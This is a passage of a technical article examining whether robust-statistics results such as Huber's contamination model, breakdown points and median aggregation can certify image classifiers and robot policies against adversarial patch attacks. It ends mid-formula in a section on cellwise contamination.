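# Huber's contamination model, breakdown points and adversarial patches: what robust statistics guarantees for image classifiers

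## Adversarial patches and the argument from robust statistics

An adversarial patch is a contiguous region of an image, of bounded size, whose pixels an attacker sets freely to change an image classifier's answer. A physical patch is usually a printed sticker placed on or near an object that a camera will capture. Robust statistics is an older field that was not developed for images. It studies how to estimate a quantity, such as the centre of a population, when a small fraction of the data is wrong in arbitrary ways, and its theorems bound how far the wrong data can move the estimate.

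Robust statistics seems well suited to adversarial patches, because its theorems concern data of which a small part is corrupt, and a patch corrupts a small part of an image and leaves the rest unchanged. Whether the theorems protect a classifier depends on how it computes a label from the pixels and on exactly what the attacker may do.

### From pixels to a label

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, each described by three numbers, one each for red, green and blue, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, therefore contains 150,528 numbers. The classifier is a function that maps these numbers to one label from a fixed list. Researchers test most of the systems discussed here on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, for which the list has 1,000 labels.

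A convolutional network, the classic design, does this in layers. Each number in a layer depends on a small window of the layer before it, so after many layers each number depends on a much larger window of the original image. The last convolutional layer is a grid far coarser than the image, and each cell holds a list of numbers, called a local feature, computed from one part of the image. The pixels that can influence a local feature form its receptive field, and neighbouring receptive fields overlap.

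The network then has to turn many local features into one answer. *Network In Network* (2013) proposed simply averaging each feature over the whole grid and computing the class scores from the averages, which discards the information about where in the image a feature came from. Many later networks put one linear layer between the averages and the scores. Since averaging is linear too, the order of the two steps makes no difference, as Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020), in *PatchGuard*, point out: one can score every local feature separately and average the scores afterwards. Write ℓᵢ(c) for the score that part i contributes to class c, and n for the number of parts. The score of the whole image for class c is then

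S(c) = (ℓ₁(c) + ℓ₂(c) + … + ℓₙ(c)) / n,

and the label is the class with the highest S(c). Seen this way, a classifier takes a mean of local opinions, and the step that combines them (here the mean) is its aggregation rule.

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*, built networks that fit this description exactly. Their BagNets compute evidence for each class from square pieces of the image 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, and average it over all pieces to get the class scores. Nothing outside a piece can affect its evidence. With 33-pixel pieces, the right label was among the top five for 87.6% of ImageNet images. The evidence is sometimes odd; for example, much of the evidence for the tench, a large fish, comes from fingers against a greenish background, because people tend to hold the fish up in photographs.

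Most networks have receptive fields much larger than 33 pixels. Vision transformers, the main alternative to convolutional networks, cut the image into pieces and use a mechanism called attention, which *Give Me Your Attention* (2022) describes as modeling global interactions among those pieces. In a vision transformer, any pixel can therefore influence any feature, and a feature is "local" only in the sense that it occupies a particular cell of the grid.

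### What the attacker may do

In the best-known demonstration, *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) photographed a table with a banana on it, and a standard network, VGG16, labelled the photograph "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put a sticker printed with their patch on the table, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. They made the patch by searching for the pixel values that maximise the average log-probability of "toaster" over many training images, with the patch at a random position, size and angle in each, so the result did not depend on any particular scene. Digitally pasting in a picture of a real toaster worked much less well.

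In *LaVAN*, Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) used smaller patches, squares of 42 by 42 pixels on images of 299 by 299, or about 2% of the area. They placed the squares near the corners to keep them off the main object. In one version of the experiment, the patches could take values outside the valid range of 0 to 1, which no photograph contains, and these patches changed the label on all 100 test images. With values kept inside the range, the success rate was still 78.9%. Levine and Feizi, in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, summarise LaVAN as bringing ImageNet accuracy down to 0%, but this matches only the result for the out-of-range patches.

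The formal definition gives the attacker every advantage except size. Let x be the original image, with values in [0,1]. Let p be a grid of zeros and ones of the same width and height, with ones exactly on the patch region, and let z be any image content with values in [0,1]. In the definition that Xiang and colleagues use, the attacked image is

x′ = (1 − p) ⊙ x + p ⊙ z,

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Outside the region x′ equals x. Inside it x′ equals z, and nothing constrains z beyond the range. The attacker chooses p from a set P, typically all squares of a given size at all positions, including right on top of the object. The attack succeeds if the label of x′ is wrong. The defender knows an upper bound on the size of the region but not where it is.

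A square patch of side m fits into a square image of side w in (w − m + 1)² positions. For the LaVAN sizes, that is 66,564 positions, and at each one the attacker sets 5,292 numbers. The attacker may also tune those numbers to a single image. Karmon and colleagues found that shifting a patch tuned to one image and position by a single pixel restored the original label. This fragility offers the defender little protection, because the definition lets the attacker retune the patch for each position. Assuming a square patch limits a guarantee only slightly. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, note that a guarantee against all squares of some size also covers any other shape that fits inside one, because the attacker can leave some pixels of the square unchanged.

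Patch attacks are easy to confuse with sparse attacks and data poisoning. In a sparse attack, the attacker may change any k pixels to any values. A patch attack is the special case in which the pixels have to form a block, as Levine and Feizi observe, so a defence against sparse attacks also works against patches of k pixels, though perhaps wastefully. In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the examples from which the classifier learns, whereas a patch appears in a single image after training is over. Machine learning research usually applies robust statistics to poisoning. For instance, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) introduces the standard model of corruption from robust statistics in its treatment of poisoning.

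### Surviving attacks and having a proof

Some early defences against patches looked effective until they were tested against attacks that took them into account. Digital Watermarking searched for dense regions where small pixel changes have a large effect on the classifier's error, and masked them out. Local Gradient Smoothing damped pixels whose values differ sharply from their neighbours', since patches tend to look noisy. Against a standard attack with a 42-pixel patch, Chiang and colleagues measured ImageNet accuracy of 56% with Digital Watermarking and 78% with Local Gradient Smoothing. When they optimised the patch with the defence taken into account, accuracy fell to 13% and 14% respectively, even though the patches were confined to the corners of the image.

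The quantity of interest is the share of images that keep the right label under every permitted patch at every permitted position. An attack tries only some of these patches and positions, so accuracy under attack is an upper bound on that share, and possibly a very loose one. A certified defence tries to prove, for each image, that no permitted patch can change the label, and the share of images for which it succeeds is a lower bound. Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues, in their 2023 survey *Certifiably Robust Perception Against Adversarial Patch Attacks*, attribute the difficulty to the words "for all", because no finite list of failed attacks establishes a claim about all permitted attacks.

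A certified defence is described by its clean accuracy and its certified accuracy. Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked test images that it classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and for which there is also a proof that no patch in the stated class can change the label, so it can never exceed clean accuracy. Without the requirement of correctness, a classifier that labels every image "toaster" would score 100%, because no patch can change its output. Its certified accuracy on 1,000 equally common classes is 0.1%.

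In *MRCert*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured 81.4% clean and 53.4% certified accuracy on ImageNet for a defence called PatchCURE. The patch was 32 by 32 pixels on images of 224 by 224, again about 2% of the area.

Certified accuracy can be far lower than accuracy under attack, because a missing certificate means only that nobody has ruled out a successful patch, not that one exists. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, on German traffic signs and wrapped it in *PatchCleanser* (2021), a certified defence that classifies many partly masked copies of the image. On 2,000 test signs, with a patch covering 2.4% of the image, clean accuracy was 96.1%, accuracy under an actual attack was 74.6%, and certified accuracy was 4.8%. Accuracy against the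 worst possible patch therefore lay somewhere between 4.8% and 74.6%. The attack targeted the network without its defence, so the upper figure is probably higher than an attack on the defended network would give. Retraining the network on masked signs, with the defence unchanged, raised certified accuracy to 60.0% and accuracy under attack to 85.7%, but lowered clean accuracy by 2.4 points.

### The transfer argument

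Proofs of this kind are hard to obtain, and robust statistics has many theorems that seem to offer what a defender needs. *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (2025) describes the field's aim as meaningful performance on data that contain a small fraction of arbitrary outliers, possibly chosen by an adversary. In Peter Huber's classical model, each observation is corrupt with the same probability ε. A standard measure of an estimator's resistance is its breakdown point, the smallest fraction of the data whose replacement can move the estimate without limit. A single bad value can move the mean this way, while moving the median without limit requires corrupting half the data, as *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) notes.

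Now put this next to the classifier. Its last step is a mean over the parts of the image, the very estimator that one bad value can ruin. A patch covers 2% of the image. If the designer replaces the mean with a median, which withstands anything short of 50%, the label ought to be safe with a great deal of room to spare. Written out, the inference needs four premises:

1. The parts of an image form a sample of the kind the theory is about.
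2. If the aggregated estimate has not broken down, the label is right.
3. Some aggregation rule tolerates a fixed fraction of corrupted parts and still classifies well.
4. A small region of the image is a small fraction of what the rule aggregates.

These premises imply that a classifier with such a rule keeps the right label under any sufficiently small patch. The patch corrupts a small fraction of the parts, and the rule tolerates that fraction. The estimate therefore does not break down, so the label is right. The argument is valid, so if its conclusion is false, at least one premise must be false.

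Researchers have already made arguments very much like this one. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (2021) defends networks that operate on graphs with an aggregation rule called the Soft Median, and proves that the rule's breakdown point approaches one half. *MedBN* (2024) replaces means with medians in an image classifier, at a step that normalises the network's internal values over a batch of test images, because one malicious image can shift a mean arbitrarily far. Its sample is a batch of images, whereas the transfer argument needs the sample to be the parts of a single image. Work on patches comes close to that. *STRAP-ViT* (Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) treats the pieces of an image that overlap a patch as statistical anomalies, which it detects and then scrambles, but the defence is empirical rather than certified. Xiang and colleagues argue in *PatchGuard*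 that once the number of corrupted local features is bounded, defending against patches reduces to finding a secure way to aggregate the features.

Each premise gets its own test in the sections that follow. It helps to see beforehand what they commit one to.

Applying Huber's model to the parts of an image assumes that the uncorrupted parts are independent draws from one distribution. This assumption is hard to justify for a photograph of a dog, which consists of some fur, an ear, a lot of lawn and perhaps a fence. Applying the model also requires first deciding what the observations are, since pixels or whole images could equally serve as the data.

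The concept of breakdown doesn't carry over directly from estimates to labels, because it describes a number that can grow without bound. A label comes from a finite list, pixel values are limited to the range from 0 to 1, and a wrong class is chosen as soon as its score is slightly ahead.

Tolerance alone is easy to achieve, since the classifier that always answers "toaster" tolerates any patch. It is harder to meet the third premise's other condition, that the classifier "still classifies well". A rule that disregards a few parts with extreme scores must still use the few parts that contain the fish (or the fingers).

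The 2% is a fraction of the pixels, but the aggregation rule combines local features, and a patch can affect every local feature whose receptive field it overlaps.

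## What Huber's model and the breakdown point guarantee

Robust statistics has two easily confused ways of describing corrupted data. Huber's contamination model concerns the random process that produces the data, while the finite-sample breakdown point concerns a fixed list of numbers, some of which an adversary has replaced. A patch corrupts neighbouring parts of an image together, which independent random errors would hardly ever do. Whether this matters depends on which description a guarantee uses.

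### Huber's mixture

Suppose that a statistician wants to estimate the centre of a population from n observations. Let G be the distribution that the observations should have, and let H be any other distribution. Huber's model, from *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (1964, reprinted in 1992), replaces G with the mixture

F = (1 − ε)G + εH

and treats the observations as independent draws from F, so that each one comes from H with probability ε. In the version that Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) define in *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing*, an adversary may pick H with full knowledge of G and of the estimator. After that, everything is chance. The adversary has no say in which observations come from H, and the corrupt values are independent of one another and of the clean ones.

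Even the number of corrupt values is random. Its expected value is εn, but the model sets no upper limit on the number itself, as *Robust Signal Detection with Quadratically Convex Orthosymmetric Constraints* (2023) points out. With ε = 0.02 and 100 observations, the expected number is two, but about 13% of such samples contain no corrupt values and about 1.5% contain six or more.

Under this model, an adversary can move the mean anywhere by putting H far enough away, however small ε is, because the mean of F is (1 − ε) times the mean of G plus ε times the mean of H. Huber's paper proposed estimators between the mean and the median. The best-known one, as presented in Loh's (2023) lecture slides *Robust statistics*, takes the deviation of each observation from a candidate centre θ, clips it to the range from −k to k, and picks the θ at which the clipped deviations sum to zero. A very large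 k gives the mean, and a k close to zero gives the median. If G is normal and H is symmetric around the same centre, the right choice of k gives the smallest worst-case variance in large samples.

### The breakdown point on nine numbers

Frank Hampel defined the breakdown point in a 1968 thesis and then in *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness* (1971). Hampel had been using linear approximations to study how an estimate responds to a tiny amount of contamination, and needed some indication of how far the approximations could be trusted. The simplest indication, as Hampel (2005) recalls in *Discussion of “Breakdown and Groups” by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, was the distance to the nearest point where the estimate becomes infinite. In this original form, the breakdown point is defined for an estimator and a population distribution, as the smallest ε such that distributions within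 distance ε of the population distribution can push the estimate arbitrarily far.

David Donoho and Huber gave a version for finite samples in 1983, and it requires no population at all. Take a list x of n numbers and an estimator T. In the notation of Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and Groups*, slightly simplified, the finite-sample replacement breakdown point is

fsbp(T, x) = (1/n) · min{ k : sup |T(y) − T(x)| = ∞ },

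where the supremum runs over all lists y that differ from x in at most k places. The adversary may pick any k places and put any numbers there.

The scores for one class from a three-by-three grid of local features might be 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 7, 8 and 9. Their mean and median are both 6. A trimmed mean discards a fixed number of the smallest and largest values and averages the rest. Discarding two at each end leaves 5, 5, 6, 7 and 7, which also average 6. Now suppose an adversary replaces each of the k smallest scores with 903.

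| Replaced values (k) | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 106 | 6.6 | 7 |
| 2 | 205.9 | 7.4 | 7 |
| 3 | 305.7 | 186.8 | 8 |
| 4 | 405.4 | 366 | 9 |
| 5 | 505.1 | 545.2 | 903 |

The value 903 is arbitrary, and a larger number would make the large entries even larger. The mean therefore breaks down at one replaced value out of nine. The trimmed mean breaks down at three, because it discards only two values at the top and the third enters the average. The median breaks down at five, when corrupt values become the majority. Some texts give the mean a breakdown point of 0 and others 1/n because some, like Loh, count the replacements an estimator can withstand, while others count the replacements needed to break it down.

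The effect also depends on which numbers the adversary replaces. Changing the 9 to 903 leaves the median and the trimmed mean at 6, because the 9 was already at the top of the list. Both shift if the adversary changes the 3 to 903 instead, because that moves a value from the bottom of the list to the top.

### Why one half is the ceiling

The median's breakdown point of 5/9 is the highest that any shift-equivariant estimator can achieve on nine numbers. An estimator is shift-equivariant if adding a constant a to every observation adds a to the estimate, as it does for the mean, the trimmed mean and the median.

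Davies and Gather prove the upper bound on the breakdown point for a large family of problems, and *Upper and Lower Bounds for Breakdown Points*, by Müller, gives a version for finite samples. The argument for the centre of a list of numbers starts by splitting the nine numbers into a group of four and a group of five. The adversary can make one corrupted list by adding a to each number in the group of five, and another by subtracting a from each number in the group of four. Every entry of the first list is a larger than the matching entry of the second, so a shift-equivariant estimator gives estimates that differ by a. At least one of them must lie a/2 or more from the original estimate. Neither list has more than five replaced values, and a can be arbitrarily large, so five replacements are enough to break any such estimator. For n numbers, the same argument gives an upper bound of ⌊(n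 + 1)/2⌋/n, where the brackets mean rounding down, and the median attains it.

Davies and Gather illustrate the reason with the six numbers 1.5, 1.8, 1.3, 1.5 + λ, 1.8 + λ and 1.3 + λ. When λ is large, the numbers form two identical clusters far apart. Nothing in the list indicates which cluster is genuine, so an estimator that treats all shifts alike has no basis for choosing between them.

The result depends on the clusters matching exactly. If 1.5 + λ becomes 1.51 + λ, they no longer do, and Davies and Gather note that one can then define a shift-equivariant estimator that doesn't break down on this sample, although the median still does. Hampel was unimpressed and guessed that this estimator's breakdown point would be only 0.005 under the distance in the original definition, which also accounts for slight changes to many observations.

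The breakdown point is limited to one half only for shift-equivariant estimators. An estimator that always returns zero, for example, never breaks down. More usefully, Davies and Gather observe that knowing in advance the range that contains the centre can raise the breakdown point to 1, and pixel values have a known range.

### Large errors before breakdown

The breakdown point accounts only for infinite errors. In the table, four corrupt values move the median from 6 to 9, the largest of the original numbers, but this doesn't count as breakdown. *The Threshold Breakdown Point* (Ke and Avella Medina, 2026) instead fixes a distance η and looks for the smallest fraction of the data whose replacement can move the estimate by at least η. On the nine numbers, this can reverse the ranking of the estimators. The median has a higher breakdown point than the trimmed mean, but moving it by 1 takes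 only one replacement, while moving the trimmed mean by 1 takes two.

One can also fix the amount of corruption and ask how far the estimate can move. For a population, the answer is the maximum bias, the largest distance between the estimate under G and the estimate under (1 − ε)G + εH over all choices of H. For the median of normal data there is an exact formula, which Loh derives in two lines. Let G be normal with centre 0 and standard deviation 1, and write Φ(b) for the probability that a draw from G falls below b. The worst H puts all its mass on one side, say far to the right. Only clean draws then fall below the median b of the mixture, so (1 − ε)Φ(b) = 1/2, and therefore

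b = Φ⁻¹( 1 / (2(1 − ε)) ).

The median's maximum bias is the normal quantile of 1/(2(1 − ε)). This is about 0.03 standard deviations at ε = 0.02, 0.14 at 0.1 and 0.97 at 0.4, and it becomes infinite only at ε = 0.5. At 40% contamination the median has therefore not broken down, but it can lie above 83% of the clean population. If a bias of half a standard deviation is enough to do damage, 28% contamination can cause it.

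For small ε the formula is close to the straight line 1.25ε. Hampel's rule of thumb is that such linear approximations are very accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point and still usable somewhat beyond half of it. The line gives 0.13 at ε = 0.1, which is close enough, but at ε = 0.4 it gives 0.50, about half the true value.

Loh shows that, for normal data, no shift-equivariant estimator has a smaller maximum bias than the median. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) explains why every estimator must have an error of at least some constant times ε. If the centres of two normal distributions differ by a small multiple of ε, an adversary can mix each distribution with its own noise distribution so that the two mixtures are identical. Even an infinite sample then contains no information about which centre is correct. Unlike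 ordinary sampling error, this error cannot be made arbitrarily small by collecting more data.

The figures for low levels of contamination are encouraging for the transfer argument. If a patch covering 2% of an image amounted to 2% contamination of a normal population of scores, it could shift the median score by only 0.03 standard deviations.

### Three adversaries

That calculation assumes that the adversary chooses H in advance and that the data are then drawn at random. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) lists Huber's model alongside two stronger kinds of contamination.

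| Adversary | When the adversary acts | What the adversary may do | Corrupt share of the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huber contamination | before the draws | mix in a distribution H with weight ε | random, ε on average |
| Total-variation contamination | before the draws | change the distribution by up to ε, both adding and removing probability | random, at most ε on average |
| Adaptive replacement | after seeing the sample | replace any εn observations with any values | never more than ε |

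The total-variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. Every Huber mixture lies within distance ε of G, as Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt note in *When does the Tukey Median work?*, but so do other distributions. Under Huber's mixture, every event keeps at least a share 1 − ε of its original probability. Suppose that 2% of the parts of a photograph show a fish and the rest show grass. Huber contamination with ε = 0.02 can reduce the fish's share only slightly. An adversary with the same ε in total variation can replace the fish entirely with something else, which is much closer to what a patch does when it lies on top of the object.

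Letting the adversary delete data roughly doubles the median's maximum bias when ε is small. For normal data, Zhu and colleagues' bounds imply that this bias rises to Φ⁻¹(1/2 + ε), which is about 0.05, 0.25 and 1.28 standard deviations at ε = 0.02, 0.1 and 0.4. The breakdown point remains one half under both kinds of contamination.

In higher dimensions, even the breakdown point can depend on the adversary. Zhu and colleagues study the Tukey median, a version of the median for vectors, defined as a point with as much data as possible on every side. For symmetric distributions in three or more dimensions, it breaks down at 1/3 under Huber contamination and at 1/4 under total-variation contamination. This could matter for image classifiers, because each local feature has a vector of scores, one per class. Taking an ordinary median for each class separately avoids the drop. Diakonikolas and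 Kane note that for normal data this keeps the error in every coordinate within a constant multiple of ε, although the errors can add up to a distance of order ε√d over d coordinates. The bound on each coordinate is the useful one here because the label depends on comparisons between individual scores.

Adaptive replacement, often called strong contamination, gives the adversary more power than Huber's model does. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) explains that the adversary sees the sample before acting and can remove observations as well as add them, neither of which Huber's model allows. A patch attacker can do both, by fitting the patch to a particular image and covering the object with it. Because the patch must be one contiguous region, this attacker is weaker than an adaptive adversary who can replace the same number of values anywhere. Any guarantee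 against adaptive replacement therefore covers the patch too, once we know how many values the patch affects.

How much seeing the data helps the adversary depends on the task. Canonne and colleagues report that estimating the mean of a normal distribution takes the same order of samples whether or not the adversary sees the data. But their formulas imply that, in very high dimensions, testing whether that mean is zero takes about 1/ε times as many samples if the adversary sees the data, ignoring logarithmic factors and computing time. At ε = 0.02, that is 50 times as many.

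Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, prove that larger samples can always make up for the advantage an adversary gains by seeing the data first. Given a procedure that works against an adversary who commits in advance, they collect a much larger sample and run the procedure on a random subset of it. The adversary then sees the data but doesn't know which observations the procedure will use. In their general bound, the larger sample grows with the fourth power of the original sample size, and they show that some polynomial increase is unavoidable. The theorem is of little direct use for image classifiers because there is no way to collect more parts of the same photograph.

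All three adversaries leave most of the data unchanged, at least on average. Lai and Bayraktar (2018), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Robust Estimators*, instead consider an attacker who may change every observation, subject to a limit on the total size of the changes. This resembles the other well-known attack on image classifiers, which alters all the pixels by amounts too small to notice. They find that the estimator least sensitive to such changes protects poorly against outliers, so a designer has to trade one kind of robustness against the other.

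### Where independence matters

The corruptions in a patch are adjacent, and one attacker designed them to work together, so they are not independent. This is a valid objection to the transfer argument under Huber's mixture model, which assumes independent draws. It doesn't apply to the finite-sample breakdown point, because the supremum in the definition covers every choice of which values to replace and what to replace them with, coordinated or not.

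The median shows this most clearly. Sort n numbers, with n odd, and let an adversary replace m of them, where m is less than n/2. The new median must lie between the original numbers that stood m places below and m places above the old one, since m replacements cannot shift the middle of the list by more than m ranks. The argument uses only the count m. In the three-by-three grid, there are 126 ways to choose four of the nine scores, and the median stays between 3 and 9 for all of them. Only four of the 126 choices form a two-by-two block. A patch that affects exactly such a block is covered, and the guarantee also pays for 122 patterns that no such patch can produce. (For a rule that treats positions differently, the pattern can matter as well as the count.)

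A guarantee under Huber's mixture may not hold against an adversary who chooses which observations to replace. Consider an estimator that reports only the first observation. With ε = 0.02, that observation is clean 98% of the time, whatever H is. But an adversary can break the estimator by replacing that one observation, so its breakdown point is 1/n. Conversely, an estimator with a breakdown point of about one half can still fail on some samples from Huber's mixture. At ε = 0.4, a sample of nine has about a 27% chance of containing five or more corrupt values, which is enough to break the median.

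Independence also matters for the clean observations when a theorem bounds the distance from the estimate to the population's true centre. Diakonikolas and Kane state such a result for the median. Suppose the number of independent normal observations is proportional to log(1/τ)/ε², and an adaptive adversary then corrupts an ε-fraction of them. The median's error is at most a constant times ε with probability at least 1 − τ. With 2,500 independent observations and no corruption, the median has a standard deviation of about 0.025, close to its maximum bias at 2% Huber contamination. If the 2,500 observations are 50 independent draws, each repeated 50 times, the standard deviation is about 0.18, although the breakdown point is still one half.

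Neighbouring parts of a photograph resemble each other much as those repeated draws do, so error rates of this kind would be far too optimistic for them. But a certificate against patches compares the label of the attacked image with its label before the attack, just as the breakdown point compares T(y) with T(x). The certificate doesn't involve a true centre, so sampling error has no role and the clean scores may depend on one another in any way. It does require a limit on how many of the scores the patch can change.

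## What counts as the sample: images, frames or pixels

A limit on the fraction of corrupt values has meaning only once the values are defined. Suppose a sticker on a road sign covers 2% of each image from an approaching car's camera. The sticker corrupts none of the classifier's training images, perhaps one in a million of the images the classifier will ever label, every frame that shows the sign, and 2% of the pixels in each of those frames. Any of these fractions could serve as ε, and some theorem of robust statistics applies to each. But the transfer argument concludes with the label of one patched image, so its first premise is useful only for a sample whose corruption determines that label.

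### Training images

In work on data poisoning, the sample is the training set, and a theorem limits how far a corrupt fraction ε can move the classifier's learned parameters. A patch attack doesn't move the parameters. Brown and colleagues used a patch to make a standard network classify a banana as a toaster. The network had learned from ordinary photographs, so ε was zero for its training set, and the theorem doesn't limit how the patch can change the label.

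After training, the classifier is a fixed function, and what matters is how it responds to an altered input. Centofanti, Dağıdır and colleagues (2026), in *Cellwise Robust Discriminant Analysis*, make this point about a much simpler classifier. Linear discriminant analysis describes each class g by its mean vector μ_g and its share π_g of the population, and all classes by one covariance matrix Σ. It then gives an input x the score

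δ_g(x) = xᵀΣ⁻¹μ_g − ½ μ_gᵀΣ⁻¹μ_g + log π_g

for class g and picks the class with the highest score. Robust estimators can protect the means and the covariance matrix from bad training data. But the score is linear in x, so adding t to coordinate j of the input changes the lead of class g over class h by t times the j-th entry of Σ⁻¹(μ_g − μ_h). Unless that entry is zero, a large enough t reverses the decision.

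For example, take two equally common classes centred at (0, 0) and (4, 4), with unit variances and no correlation. The boundary between them is the line x₁ + x₂ = 4. Changing one coordinate of a point at the first centre to a value above 4 moves it across the boundary, even if the classifier uses the true centres. Centofanti and colleagues show a similar case with three classes, in which the usual rule misclassifies two new points because each has one bad coordinate.

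Training can still affect a classifier's robustness to patches. Saxena and colleagues raised certified accuracy on traffic signs by retraining their network on masked images. The gain came from the network learning to handle incomplete signs, and a bound on poisoned training data would not have predicted it.

### Test images

The sample could also be the n images that a finished classifier receives, of which an attacker patches a fraction ε. Let aᵢ be 1 if the classifier labels image i correctly and 0 otherwise. Accuracy is the mean of the aᵢ. Changing one aᵢ moves the mean by at most 1/n, so accuracy falls by at most ε. The mean is robust here because no aᵢ can be arbitrarily large.

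If a classifier has 80% clean accuracy on 10,000 images and an attacker patches 2% of them (ε = 0.02), its accuracy is still at least 78%. This bound doesn't help the owner of a patched image, because it holds even if the classifier gets all 200 patched images wrong. It holds for every classifier, defended or not, because the proof doesn't depend on how the classifier handles patches. Certified accuracy allows the attacker to patch every image, which corresponds to ε = 1, and there the bound guarantees only that accuracy is at least zero.

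This bound doesn't depend on the size of the patch either. In *On Robust Mean Estimation under Coordinate-level Corruption*, Liu, Park and colleagues (2020) show that total-variation distance can be the same whether an adversary corrupts one coordinate of each affected observation or all of them. In their example, points are spread evenly over a square. One adversary changes both coordinates of a quarter of the points and one coordinate of another half. A second adversary changes only the horizontal coordinate of three quarters of the points. The total-variation distance is 3/4 in both cases, although the first adversary has changed half of all the coordinates and the second only three eighths. Liu and colleagues propose a distance that counts the changed coordinates instead. If every image has a patch on 2% of its area, 100% of the images have changed, but on average at most 2% of their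 coordinates have.

A defence that uses a batch of test images as its sample protects the clean images in the batch from the malicious ones. *MedBN*, for instance, keeps one malicious image from distorting the normalisation of the rest, but that image still goes through the network with its patch intact.

### Repeated looks at one scene

A camera usually takes many pictures of the same object, and a system that combines them has a more promising sample. *Median Temporal Ensembling* (Jiang, 2026) studies this for simulated robot arms. The robot's policy, the network that turns camera images into movements, predicts a short trajectory from each observation. The robot executes only the first few steps before the policy predicts again, so several predictions cover each moment, usually seven or eight in the main configuration. The standard way to combine them is a weighted mean, which one corrupt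 prediction can move without limit. Jiang changes only this step, replacing the mean with a median taken separately for each coordinate of the movement.

If fewer than half the predictions are corrupt, each coordinate of the median stays within the range of the clean predictions, whatever values the corrupt ones take. This follows from the same argument from ranks as for the grid of nine scores.

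Jiang checked this on two tasks, putting a can into a bin and fitting a square nut on a peg. The attacker altered the observations behind selected predictions, changing each input value by at most 0.03. In the 53,704 timesteps where at least one prediction but fewer than half were corrupt, the median never left the range of the clean predictions. The mean left it in 81% to 93% of them, depending on the setting. When exactly half were corrupt, the median left the range in 71% to 84% of timesteps, because the median of an even number of values averages the two middle ones, and one of these can be corrupt.

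The effect on the task itself was large in some settings. On the can task, with an attack on three consecutive predictions out of every seven, the success rate over 200 episodes rose from 0.335 with the mean to 0.675 with the median. The median succeeded in 78 episodes where the mean failed, and the reverse happened in 10. Without an attack, both rules succeed every time on this task. The guarantee doesn't cover the whole episode, because when eight predictions cover a moment, four of them can be corrupt (three from one burst and one from the next), which is a tie. Jiang also simulated an attacker who acts only where the guarantee holds and shifts the result as harmfully as possible within the clean range. The success rate then stayed at 0.88 or above, so ties probably account for most of the remaining failures.

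Across 25 combinations of task, configuration and corruption level, the median was never worse than the mean, and it was significantly better in 15 after a correction for multiple comparisons. It helped less with blank camera frames, which cut the success rate with the can from 1.00 to 0.51. The median raised it only to 0.69, because a policy given a blank frame often proposes a wrong movement that is still within the range of the clean proposals, and a median cannot reject it.

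The median also kept its advantage under a stronger attack, because the guarantee depends on the number of corrupt predictions, not the effort behind them. When the attacker took ten times as many optimisation steps, the median still recovered about three quarters of the success lost to the attack. Jiang compares this with a defence that trains the network to react less to a patch. On the can task, that defence recovered 44% of the lost success under a published patch, but only 7% after Jiang raised the step size used to optimise the patch.

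All this depends on most of the predictions being clean, but a patch that stays in view corrupts all of them. Jiang proves a theorem about the case where corruption adds the same vector b to every prediction. The differences between predictions then stay the same, and so does any statistic that depends only on them, however large b is. Any shift-equivariant rule for combining the predictions, such as the mean, the median or any other quantile, shifts by exactly b. For example, if seven predicted gripper heights are 20, 20, 21, 21, 21, 22 and 22 centimetres and a patch adds 5 to each, the median moves from 21 to 26 and the spread does not change.

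A real patch only approximates this, since it looks slightly different from one frame to the next. In Jiang's tests, the approximation was close enough that the median did no better than the mean. Under a published patch that stayed in the scene, both had a success rate of 0.19, and they differed in only three of 200 episodes. Two published monitors that check for disagreement between overlapping predictions also failed. One never raised an alarm and the other raised one in 2% of episodes, although the patch had reduced the success rate to 0.04.

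When Jiang instead attacked every observation separately, the corrupt predictions differed in size, so the theorem about equal shifts no longer applied. Both monitors raised the alarm in 98% of the can episodes, but the robot still failed every time. The median's guarantee did not apply either, because every prediction was corrupt.

The same goes for a classifier that votes over 30 frames of a road sign. If a lorry hides the sticker but not the sign in 16 frames, and the classifier reads those correctly, a majority vote gives the right label whatever happens in the other 14. If the sticker is visible in all 30, the corrupt fraction is 1. A patch tuned to a single image, like those of Karmon and colleagues, might still fail in most frames, but an attacker facing a moving camera would optimise the patch over many views, as Brown and colleagues did.

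### Rows and cells

If every frame contains the patch, the only clean data are the pixels within each frame that the patch doesn't cover. Statisticians usually arrange data in a table with one row per observation and one column per variable. For colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, each row is an image and there are 150,528 columns. Casewise contamination corrupts whole rows and leaves the other rows intact, while cellwise contamination corrupts single entries within rows. Huber's mixture is casewise when applied to vectors.

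Alqallaf, Van Aelst and colleagues (2009), in *Propagation of Outliers in Multivariate Data*, gave one model for both. In the notation of Hubert, Raymaekers and Rousseeuw (2026), in *Cellwise Outliers*, a row of the observed table is

X_ε = A ⊙ X + (1 − A) ⊙ Z,

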